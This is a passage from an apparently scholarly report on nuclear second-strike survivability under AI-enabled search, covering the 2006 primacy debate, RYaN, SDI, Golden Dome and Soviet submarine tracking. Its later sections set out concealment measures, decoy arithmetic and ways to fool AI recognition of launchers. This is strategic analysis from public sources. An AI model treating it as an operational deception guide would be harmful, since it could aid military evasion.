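American war plans fit the damage-limitation view. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006) reports that the Pentagon required forces able to destroy at least 70 to 90 per cent of Soviet targets in each of four categories, one of which was nuclear forces. The 1991 plan assigned 69 warheads to a single radar north of Moscow to be sure of hitting it. The planners clearly thought that destroying most Soviet nuclear weapons was worth enormous effort, even though they did not expect to destroy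 them all.

The Russian analyst Safranchuk reported in *Beyond MAD* (2006) that, in the prevailing view, the United States would find even a single nuclear explosion in any large city unacceptable. If so, even a great nuclear advantage would be of little use.

Both views could be right about different situations. An American president who could simply leave Russia alone would hardly accept losing one city in exchange for a successful first strike, but one who expected a Russian launch at any moment might accept losing two cities to save eighteen. Winter-Levy says that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question whose answer depends on the stakes and the leader. A rival's planners therefore have to guess how an American president would reason in a severe crisis, and cautious ones will not assume that one surviving missile would be enough to deter a first strike.

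Chinese planners appear to be closer to the view that a few weapons are enough. For decades China kept a very small force, and its doctrine was to have enough weapons to guarantee some retaliation, without fixing a number. We can't tell from the hundreds of new silos whether its leaders have changed their minds, or whether they still want only a few weapons to survive and now think they need many more to be sure of those few.

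Russian planners seem to want much more than a few surviving warheads. Russia maintains thousands of warheads and has always cared about staying level with the United States, even though its official policy of keeping forces that can inflict unacceptable damage under any conditions sounds like the view that a few are enough. Part of the reason is status, which has little to do with survivability. Safranchuk described a Russian belief that, without nuclear weapons, the United States "would not care about us at all". Losing even part of the arsenal would matter to a state that values it as a source of status.

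These judgements rest on published doctrine, scholars' writings and the forces each country has built, because the war plans are secret. If these judgements are right, China would become seriously alarmed only when it expected almost none of its nuclear forces to survive a first strike, whereas Russia would object much earlier.

### The nuclear primacy debate of 2006

In 2006 two American scholars argued in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine that officials around the world read, that Russia and China were about to lose their second strikes. The episode shows how governments and experts react to a public claim of this kind, although the argument did not involve AI.

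Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, wrote that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. American missiles had become more accurate while Russian forces decayed. Russian missile submarines made about two patrols a year, compared with 60 in 1990, and most of the time all nine were in port. Russia's mobile missiles rarely left their bases. Its radar network also had a gap facing the Pacific, so if American submarines fired from there, Russian leaders would probably not know until the warheads exploded.

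To test the idea, Lieber and Press built a computer model of a surprise attack on Russia, using standard unclassified formulas. They aimed the most accurate American weapons at the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. It still succeeded when they made American weapons 20 per cent less accurate or only 70 per cent reliable, or made Russian silos 50 per cent harder. By their description, they changed one assumption at a time, so the tests do not show what would happen if several were wrong together.

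China looked even weaker. It had 18 single-warhead intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions. They were kept unfuelled, with their warheads in storage, and took about two hours to fuel. Lieber and Press thought an American strike could succeed even if China was already on alert, and that this would remain true for a decade or more.

They cautioned that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and said they did not think one likely. But they argued that the United States was deliberately seeking primacy. The navy was giving its most common submarine warhead a new fuse that let it explode at ground level, a capability useful mainly against very hard targets such as silos.

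The Pentagon rejected this claim about American intentions. A senior official called it "an erroneous inference" and pointed out that the United States had been cutting its forces. Blair and Chen also thought that the United States had not deliberately pursued a disarming strike. They gave more weight to the objection that Russia might launch its missiles before the American warheads arrived. They thought the warheads would probably arrive first, but only by a few seconds to a few minutes, a margin no cautious American planner would rely on. They largely agreed with Lieber and Press about the dangers. If Russian forces were as exposed as the model suggested, a crisis would put Moscow under strong pressure to disperse its weapons and perhaps to fire first.

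The condition of Russia's forces was the most contested part of Lieber and Press's model. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, called their assumptions about it questionable, and other Russian specialists agreed that they had exaggerated the forces' decay. Survival depends so heavily on how many weapons are out of port or garrison that a small error about the forces' condition could have reversed the result.

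According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* (2006), the article "rang alarm bells" in Moscow, though Russian experts conceded that some of it was true. Safranchuk collected the responses, which had surprisingly little to do with the model. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, said that American primacy was a fiction for now but could become real if Russia kept underfunding its defences. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister, called the article a provocation and feared it would weaken Russia's pro-Western liberals. The strategist Sergey Karaganov suspected a plot to make Russia waste money on weapons, or to damage its relations with China by making Russia look weak. President Putin said soon afterwards that nuclear weapons remained a top priority, but announced nothing specific.

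In Safranchuk's reading, Russian experts were not in denial about American primacy; they worried about it but didn't believe it had arrived. He predicted that once Russia believed it had, Moscow would do whatever was needed to restore the balance.

Chinese commentators mostly dismissed the argument. Shen Dingli, a scholar in Shanghai, called absolute nuclear hegemony a fantasy in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. At a semi-official meeting with Americans in Beijing that June, the Chinese delegation repeated that China would not use nuclear weapons first. Three years later, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi took the problem more seriously in a study summarized in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Investigation of China* (2009). They calculated that China's new mobile missiles had become somewhat more vulnerable because the United States had moved missile submarines to the Pacific,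 which shortened flight times. They still concluded that fairly cheap countermeasures could protect China's ability to retaliate.

It is hard to know whether China's leaders agreed with the commentators. Christensen (2012), in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Evolution*, argued that the effect of China's new weapons on its relations with the United States depended partly on whether its leaders believed they were only now acquiring a secure second strike. If they did, they must have spent decades thinking they lacked one, without rushing to build a large arsenal. Outsiders didn't know in 2012 what the leaders believed, and the public comments of 2006 could not settle the question, because governments have good reasons to sound calm about their own weakness.

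Both countries strengthened their forces in the following years, but nobody can show that the article caused it. Russia was already trying to replace its ageing missiles, and China's big silo fields came about fifteen years later. Both also had American missile defences to worry about. The 2006 debate is better evidence about first reactions than about policy. A claim of primacy that experts can check against known forces is likely to produce angry disbelief and suspicion about motives, and supporters of higher military spending will use it to argue their case. Russian or Chinese experts would find a claim about secret AI much harder to refute, so the disbelief might not last as long.

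### Operation RYaN

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders believed, on weak evidence, that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers so in May 1981. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack. They named the search RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

Moscow gave its intelligence officers in other countries lists of possible signs of an attack to watch for. In London these included how many windows were lit at government offices at night and the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Officials in Moscow then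 treated the reports as confirmation.

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power using some 40,000 weighted items, and its precise scores made a guess look like a measurement. The model set American power at 100. Soviet leaders felt reasonably safe at 60 or more, according to a 1990 review by a US presidential intelligence board, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

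The United States was not preparing a surprise attack, but it was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and its navy was exercising aggressively near Soviet waters. Soviet officers had good reason to worry about what these forces could do, but they wrongly treated those capabilities as evidence of what Washington intended. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Central Europe on higher alert. How close Soviet leaders came to expecting war is still disputed. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that the leaders had not really feared an attack, but according to the 1990 review, the fear might have been genuine.

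The method failed to account for how often the signs appear when no attack is coming. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that an enemy is preparing an attack this year, and that a particular set of signs, such as lights on at night, appears 90 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. When the signs appear, the chance that the enemy is preparing an attack is still only about 0.9 per cent. Longer lists of signs make false alarms more likely, because some of the signs will always be present in a large foreign capital. An intelligence service with modern AI could watch millions of signs, and it would raise many false alarms unless it also tracked how often they appeared in ordinary times.

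In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, doubted that the evidence made sense and reported a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses the case to warn that an officer who trusts an AI system too much might not question it the way Petrov did.

### False alarms and missed threats

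A rival can fear a capability that the AI leader doesn't have, or fail to notice one that it does. The Soviet Union made the first mistake when it feared an attack that wasn't coming and used RYaN to look for signs of it. It may also have made the second, by failing for a time to notice that the United States was tracking its submarines.

Horowitz describes a pattern that could produce both. People often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after some disappointments, even though it has kept improving. He is writing about armed forces and their own AI, but rivals read the same news and could go through the same cycle. A Russian general might believe exaggerated claims about American submarine detection in one decade and, after those prove false, ignore accurate ones in the next.

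While the capability remains unlikely, a rival is probably more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real threat. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader can find most of a rival's hidden weapons. The rival has a 40 per cent chance of believing this if it is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The rival would then be alarmed 22 per cent of the time, and about four-fifths of those alarms would be false. Rendall and colleagues note that such fears, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

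Several signs would suggest a false alarm. The rival's officials would cite company announcements and newspaper stories instead of observations of actual sensors. Its intelligence officers would receive lists of things to confirm and get no credit for finding contrary evidence. The rival might raise its alert level while American submarines and aircraft were behaving normally.

It is harder to recognise that a rival has missed a threat, because its behaviour would not change. Its missile submarines would keep to the same routes and its mobile launchers to the same exercise grounds. Its military writers would go on discussing interceptors and satellites, which they can see, and write little about data processing. It would dismiss frequent encounters with American attack submarines as coincidence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction,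 and a government that thinks this way is unlikely to look for its effects. But a rival that shows no reaction may have learned about the capability from a spy and be keeping quiet to protect the source while it works on countermeasures.

The most dangerous case may be one in which the rival misses a threat and then discovers it suddenly. If a leak during a crisis revealed that the United States had been tracking most of China's launchers for two years, Beijing would have no time to dig tunnels or build submarines. It would have to choose among measures that take only hours, such as dispersing its launchers, loosening control over them or preparing to fire early. It would also have little reason to believe American assurances about what else the United States could see.

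## Using missile defence and submarine tracking as precedents

Two kinds of American programme have threatened Moscow's ability to retaliate. Missile defences might have shot down the weapons that survived an American first strike, and American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines to be able to sink them before they fired. We know roughly what the United States did in both cases and how Moscow responded, but Soviet and Russian motives are often harder to establish.

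### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would look for ways to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was nicknamed Star Wars because many of its proposed weapons were lasers and interceptors in orbit.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of a senior Soviet defence official to reconstruct how Moscow responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Podvig found that Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, since even a weak defence might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The United States was also improving its counterforce weapons and preparing to put missiles in Europe, so Soviet leaders saw SDI as part of a larger effort.

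The Soviet government at first did little about Reagan's 1983 missile-defence plan. The commission that oversaw Soviet arms production met about 20 times in the third quarter of that year, and none of the meetings dealt with the plan. In August the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier policies. An expert commission then concluded that the United States was unlikely to have even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical, because they had abandoned their own missile-defence laser in 1978.

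The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic, because it could use SDI to ask for money. In July 1985 the government approved two huge research programmes, intended to give the country the technology for its own layered missile defence by 1995. The industry put nearly every Soviet space project into them, including the Mir space station. One was Skif, a laser-armed spacecraft project dating from 1976. In early 1987 officials removed the weapons experiments from its test flight, probably to protect the arms talks. The craft failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

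By then Soviet leaders had found a cheaper answer. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit collapsed over SDI, the Politburo asked for countermeasures, and by July 1987 it had a detailed plan. A missile is most exposed in its first few minutes of flight, when its engines burn brightly and all its warheads are still together. Faster-burning engines would shorten this phase, and rotating the missile would stop a laser from heating one spot for long. Engineers also studied a heavy missile that would split early into eight upper stages, giving interceptors eight targets instead of one. Other weapons would attack the American satellites.

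The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures. It planned to deploy them if arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences, and they could only have come with the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. But Podvig argues that the plan gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

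Podvig's documents count against the view of some American writers that SDI forced the Soviet Union into concessions by confronting it with a race it could not afford. Few of the Soviet projects were new, so they added little to military spending, and the cost of defence became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the main decisions had been made. The documents come largely from one adviser's collection, though, and can't establish what every Soviet leader privately feared. The countermeasures were never tested against the system, because the United States did not build it.

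### Treaty withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to very small missile defences. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. It then built 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a North Korean attack. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11 warheads, while Russia had well over a thousand on long-range missiles.

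President Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. As in the 2006 debate over nuclear primacy, Russians worried more about what American forces might become able to do than about what they could already do. Russia's first response, which required no spending, was to abandon START II the day after the withdrawal took effect. That treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are a simple way to overwhelm a missile defence.

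In March 2018 Putin presented several unusual weapons and said they were a response to American missile defence. One was Avangard, a glide vehicle that separates from its rocket and flies through the upper atmosphere. An ordinary warhead follows a predictable arc through space, but a glide vehicle can turn, and it flies low enough that ground radars detect it late. Interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot reach it in the atmosphere. Russia put the first Avangards on duty in December 2019, 18 years after Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

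The idea for such weapons was much older than the American withdrawal, which Putin said in 2020 had forced Russia to begin developing them. In 1987 a Soviet design bureau proposed Albatros, a missile with a glide vehicle, to defeat SDI. According to Podvig, the vehicle flew twice in 1990. The Soviet collapse interrupted the tests, and when Russia flew the vehicle again in February 2004, it described the test as a response to the new American defences. Avangard came from the same design bureau, and specialists generally regard it as a descendant of Albatros. If they are right, the weapon took nearly 33 years from decision to deployment, and the treaty withdrawal helped revive it.

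Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly low for thousands of kilometres and approach the United States from undefended directions. At least five Russian specialists died in a 2019 explosion that Western governments linked to the missile. In October 2025 Russia reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres that lasted about 15 hours. Poseidon is a huge nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target, so missile defences could not intercept it. Russian television revealed the design in 2015, apparently by accident, and Putin announced a test under nuclear power in October 2025. At the end of that year there was no public evidence that either weapon was in service. Russia has not said when it decided to build them, but the October 2025 tests came almost 24 years after Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

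Russia hardly needed these weapons to get past 44 interceptors, though they would help protect it against a much larger defence. They offer less protection against an attacker who can find Russian forces, because Avangard is carried by missiles in silos whose positions are known, and Poseidon depends on its submarine staying hidden.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The project, soon renamed Golden Dome, revived the idea of interceptors in orbit.

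Golden Dome's cost depends on which system the United States builds. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a system carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, estimates $185 billion over ten years for his own programme. The totals differ more than sixfold, but the annual averages, $60 billion and $18.5 billion, differ only about threefold. Hussein (2026) reported that the CBO described its design as "one illustrative approach". The CBO also found that this system might still fail against a major attack by a peer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

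Guetlein's plans are much more modest than the order. He said in September 2026 that the priority was to stop an attempt to kill American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", which usually means a state such as North Korea. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing defences, and the second, due in 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for interceptors in space, and flight tests begin in 2027.

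Uncertain funding may slow the project further. Congress provided $24.4 billion in 2025 (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*), but nearly all of the $17.5 billion requested for 2027 depended on a special spending bill that Congress might never pass. In late November 2026 the White House asked for $5 billion as a stopgap and warned that production could not continue without it (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*). Days earlier, the project's deputy director had said that work was going ahead on money already committed.

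Russia and China objected to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, before its design was settled. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, they accused the United States of deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). Xi and Putin condemned the project together again in May 2026. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, a study of Chinese and Russian commentary, found that analysts in both countries see the system as a greater threat to their second strikes than earlier American programmes. Many of these analysts doubt that it will work, and the Russians are optimistic about defeating it. The study predicts that both governments will choose countermeasures that exploit their own strengths rather than copy the American system.

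The two governments' actions so far are less clear. In early February 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened a military response if the United States put parts of Golden Dome in Greenland. Nine days later the foreign minister said that Russia would keep to the limits of New START, which had just expired, as long as the United States did. In November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed that nuclear war should never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. There is no public sign that either government has begun a new weapon specifically to counter Golden Dome. This is only weak evidence of restraint, since outsiders learned the details of the Soviet decisions of 1985 and 1987 from archives that opened years later.

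### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

American tracking of Soviet missile submarines was more dangerous to Moscow than any of these missile defences, because it worked for a time. The Soviet Union's first large class of modern missile submarines, which NATO called Yankee, went to sea in the late 1960s. Their missiles could fly only about 2,400 kilometres, so the boats had to cross the ocean and patrol near the American coast. On the way they passed US Navy microphones fixed to the seabed, which could detect the noisy boats at long range. American stations could also locate some of their radio transmissions. An American attack submarine could then find a boat and follow it. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* trailed a Yankee for more than six weeks.

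Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that scholars have underrated such successes. They describe large American investments in finding submarines and mobile missiles, and conclude that second-strike forces were "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". Their history is a good reason to doubt that submarines are automatically safe. It is weaker evidence that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, which would have required trailing every Soviet missile submarine at once. The Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos.

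According to a book passage quoted in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, the tracking worked only while Soviet submarines stayed fairly noisy and kept patrolling the open sea, and while their commanders remained unaware of how often the Americans followed them. The United States gradually lost all of these advantages. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union secret material about submarines from the late 1960s until 1985, which helped lead the Soviet navy to change its war plans.

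The most important change was in where Soviet submarines patrolled. In 1972 the Soviet navy received the first of its Delta submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, off Russia's northern coast. The boats no longer had to cross the Atlantic, so the navy could keep them in home waters defended by aircraft, surface ships and attack submarines. Western analysts called these areas bastions. Haas dates the shift towards them to between 1960 and 1981. In the 1980s the Soviet Union also began to build much quieter boats.

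Soviet designers started work on the Delta's missile in the mid-1960s, before the first Yankee went to sea, so the Delta was not a reply to the tracking. The designers may have expected the Americans to hunt their submarines, and a longer range was useful in any case. When the tracking became a problem, the Soviet navy was lucky to have a suitable weapon nearly ready. It had no similar solution for its 34 Yankees, which still had to leave home waters to reach most American targets.

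Bastions did not make the newer boats completely safe either. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes American plans in the 1980s to threaten Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. The Soviet navy had to use much of its strength to guard them. But American officials also learned from intelligence that they would lose more of their own submarines than they had expected, and had to rewrite their war plan. Some Soviet missile submarines would probably have survived long enough to fire, a considerable improvement for the Soviets over the early 1970s.

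### How long the responses took

The table measures each delay from the first clear sign of the threat. For submarine tracking, that sign is the *Lapon*'s patrol, although the Soviet navy may not have learned about such patrols until later.

| Threat | Response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI, March 1983 | Public accusations | March 1983 | Days |
| SDI | Approval of research on a Soviet equivalent | July 1985 | 2 years |
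| SDI | Plan for cheap countermeasures | July 1987 | 4 years |
| SDI | First flight of a glide vehicle | 1990 | 7 years |
| SDI | Improved anti-satellite weapon in service | April 1991 | 8 years |
| Notice of treaty withdrawal, December 2001 | Russia leaves START II | June 2002 | 6 months |
| Treaty withdrawal | Glide vehicle flies again | February 2004 | 2 years |
| Treaty withdrawal | Avangard in service | December 2019 | 18 years |
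| Treaty withdrawal | Long Burevestnik flight; Poseidon test under nuclear power | October 2025 | 24 years |
| Golden Dome, January 2025 | Joint Russian and Chinese accusation | May 2025 | 3 months |
| Submarine tracking, 1969 | First Delta submarine in service | 1972 | 3 years |
| Submarine tracking | 36 Deltas in service | 1982 | 13 years |
| Submarine tracking | Much quieter missile submarines | Mid-1980s | About 15 years |

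Diplomatic replies took days to months, and funding decisions took two to four years. New hardware took at least seven years unless the rival had started work on it before the threat appeared.

A government that thought it was about to lose its second strike could probably build faster than this. Podvig notes that none of the Soviet missile improvements was a crash programme, and the collapse of the Soviet Union delayed the glide vehicle by more than a decade. Russia also had little reason to hurry Avangard while its older missiles could get through. These delays are a reasonable guide to how long a rival would take if it were only uneasy.

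Even a much faster hardware programme might be too slow against AI. If the AI leader could exploit a software breakthrough within one year, and the rival needed three years to notice it and eight more to deploy new hardware, the window of vulnerability would last ten years. If the rival could deploy in four years instead of eight, the window would still last six. SDI opened no such window because Reagan announced it on television long before anyone could build it.

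### How well the precedents fit AI

Missile defence is a good precedent for AI threats that a rival could see coming, such as new satellites or interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and senators have argued about Golden Dome's budget in public hearings. Submarine tracking is a closer precedent for threats that come from better processing of existing data. It is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union owed much of its recovery to a spy and to a missile it had begun developing for other reasons.

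The weapons themselves are uncertain evidence of fear, because governments buy weapons for many reasons. The Soviet defence industry wanted funds and wanted to match American weapons. Two weeks after the second American test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, and the industry did not claim that it was a response to SDI. Prestige and domestic politics probably played a part in Putin's 2018 speech, which he gave less than three weeks before a presidential election. The ships and aircraft that guarded the bastions also served to keep American aircraft carriers away from the Soviet coast. China's nuclear build-up could likewise be meant for a war over Taiwan as well as for protection against a first strike.

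Start dates help to separate these motives. If a programme began before the threat, the threat can at most have sped it up or saved it from cancellation. Three of the Soviet anti-SDI projects reached flight tests by 1990. Albatros and a new anti-satellite interceptor began after Reagan's speech, but the third was an upgrade of an anti-satellite weapon from the 1970s. Most of the larger projects under the SDI label, including Skif and the Moscow missile defence, were older than SDI. Counting every programme on the list as a reaction would greatly overestimate how strongly Moscow reacted.

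Moscow also never came close to losing all its means of retaliation. It could spend four years studying countermeasures because its existing missiles would still have got through. Its most drastic precaution in this period was probably Perimeter, a backup system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were dead. Moscow did not attack the United States to stop SDI or the submarine tracking, but that does not show how it would have behaved if its whole force had been exposed.

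Four cases are too few to rule out an attack, even if they did resemble a future threat from AI. If a rival had had a 50 per cent chance of attacking in each case, there would still be a 6 per cent chance that none of the four led to an attack, and one of them, Golden Dome, is not over yet. All four also involve Moscow, which had a large arsenal and an experienced weapons industry. China has been responding to missile defence for long enough to provide some evidence of its own, but Pakistan and North Korea have far smaller arsenals and could not develop an Avangard or a Delta nearly as quickly as Moscow did.

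## Weighing concealment and a larger arsenal

A threatened state can make its existing missiles harder to find, often with little more than trucks, netting and new orders to the crews. It can also build more missiles, which takes longer and costs much more. Either option is quicker than developing a new kind of weapon, which takes two decades.

### Cheap ways to hide

The table lists the main measures. Its last two columns are rough judgements, because governments do not publish accident rates for missile convoys or prices for decoys.

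| Measure | Effect on the search | Main cost or danger | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving garrison at irregular times | Old sightings become useless | Road accidents, worn-out vehicles, warheads on public roads | Hours to days |
| Moving at night | Defeats ordinary cameras, but not radar or heat sensors | More crashes | Days |
| Radio silence | Removes signals that give away a unit's position | Headquarters can't confirm that a crew received an order | At once |
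| Netting | Hides the vehicle's shape; special nets also weaken its heat and radar echo | Crews need time to put it up and take it down | Weeks to months |
| Decoy launchers | Adds targets the attacker must check or hit | Decoys need crews and guards to look real | Months to two years |
| Tunnels | Hides launchers from satellites completely | An attacker can block the entrances | Years, unless they exist already |
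| Jamming radar satellites | Fills their images with noise | Shows that something is there; may look like the start of an attack | Days, with equipment in stock |
| False submarine sounds | Sends hunters after nothing | Confuses the navy's own sonar | Months to years |
| Attacking satellites | Removes the sensors | May start the war | Minutes to days, with weapons in service |

Decoys are especially useful because they work even against sensors that detect everything. On the assumptions used earlier, an attacker whose information was seven or eight minutes old would need about 594 warheads to destroy Russia's 198 road-mobile launchers. If Russia sent out nine convincing decoys with each launcher, the attacker would face 1,980 targets and need 5,940 warheads, far more than the United States has.

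Better software would reduce that number, but it would also make mistakes. If it recognised 90 per cent of the decoys, the attacker would need about 1,130 warheads. If it also mistook 2 per cent of the real launchers for decoys, about four launchers would survive on average, and there would be only a 2 per cent chance that it missed none. The attacker could set the software to classify more doubtful cases as launchers, but would then have to fire at more decoys.

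Even crude decoys have worked in conventional wars. Aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers throughout the 1991 Gulf War without a single confirmed kill, partly because Iraq used decoys. War on the Rocks reports that Ukraine confused Russian forces with rudimentary decoys in 2022. But neither country was hiding from an advanced AI, and both needed only to save some of their weapons for a while.

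Empty silos can also serve as decoys, whether or not China planned it that way. According to Breaking Defense's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's latest report on China's armed forces, China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its new fields. An attacker who could not tell which silos held missiles would have to target all of them. At two warheads per silo, it would use 640 warheads to destroy perhaps 100 missiles.

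Several of these measures cost little money but weaken the leadership's control. At an invented rate of one serious accident per 2 million kilometres, 100 missile launchers driving 50 kilometres a day would have about one a year. Leaders must also trust the crews with the warheads. Kristensen (2026) estimates that China had only about 34 warheads fitted to missiles in January 2026. Since 2023, President Xi has removed several leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. A launcher hidden without its warhead can't retaliate until the warhead arrives, and satellites might track the delivery.

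False submarine sounds would work much as decoys do on land. A navy could drop many devices that play recordings of a missile submarine, and each could draw an attack submarine away for hours or days. The navy would also want to change how its real submarines sound from time to time, because a program trained on old recordings might miss them. It would have to keep track of its own devices to avoid chasing them itself.

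Attacks on satellites are the riskiest measure in the table. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a way to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Kristensen and colleagues report that in April 2025 a Russian satellite believed to be linked to the project appeared to be spinning out of control. A nuclear explosion in space could disable a large constellation at once, which would matter if the AI leader had too many cheap satellites to shoot down one by one. But it would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites. And if it disabled the American satellites that watch for missile launches, American leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

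At least one rival, China, is already preparing to deceive AI. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe how the Chinese army teaches troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to enemy software. The training is for war in general, and Singer and Graham do not link it to nuclear launchers, but missile crews could learn the same skills.

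### Deception against very capable AI

American commanders have long expected sensors and computers to defeat such tricks. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, thinks such predictions fail for reasons that better AI will not remove. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argues that AI may help the hider at least as much as the finder.

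The argument for concealment is that the hider knows more about its own forces than the searcher does. Russia can photograph its own launchers with its own radar, in any weather and under any kind of net. The United States has to learn what they look like from whatever images its satellites capture, some of which may show fakes that Russia has planted. AI lets the hider exploit this advantage systematically. In one common method, two programs are trained against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. A state could use the same method to design decoys and false radio traffic, keeping only those that fooled its best detection software.

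Geist and Blumenthal describe a "fog of war machine", an automated planner that would decide where to put real launchers, decoys and false signals so that an enemy can't make sense of the battlefield. In a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) lists faked images, imitated signals and radar deception among the methods it would use. No state is known to have built such a machine for its nuclear forces.

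The hider has an advantage, but a smaller one than this description suggests. Russia would be testing its decoys against Russian software, and American software might detect different features. American satellites have also photographed launchers at known bases for years, so the United States has images of real ones. RAND studied attempts to hide objects by exploiting quirks in recognition software and concluded that they are hard to carry out in practice because they require so much knowledge of the system. It also found that combining several types of sensor makes them less effective, and that simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and work better. A decoy that fools radar, heat sensors and cameras at once will cost more than one that fools only cameras. A rival should therefore probably rely more on tunnels and simple, sturdy decoys than on decoys designed to exploit quirks in software.

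Geist's book also makes two arguments about the limits of computing, which Lin (2025) sets out in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. One concerns unreliable data. A satellite picture might show a decoy, a sensor might be faulty, and a spy might work for the other side. To decide which reports to ignore, the finder needs a theory of how they go wrong. It can't get that theory from the reports alone, and gathering more won't help if the enemy has tampered with those too.

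The other argument comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly problems become harder as they grow. Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar trucks, then photographs them again ten minutes later. There are 10! ways to match the trucks in the two pictures, or about 3.6 million. A third picture raises the number of possible histories to (10!)², about 13 trillion, and with 20 trucks the number would be roughly 6 × 10³⁶. For two pictures, a computer can find the best match quickly without trying every possibility. For three or more, no known method is fast in every case.

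Geist concludes that extra sensors rule out some false pictures of the battlefield but increase the computing power needed faster than anyone can add computers. Geist and Moon's later *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (RAND, 2025) offers a framework for identifying the fundamental limits of very general AI.

These results apply to the worst case, a limitation Lin acknowledges, and most real cases may be much easier. An approximate answer also takes far less computing than a perfect one, if its simplifying assumptions are sound. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same objection, arguing that a problem that is intractable in general may have a shortcut in a particular case. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* also rejects the idea that complexity theory will keep AI weak, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can have large practical effects.

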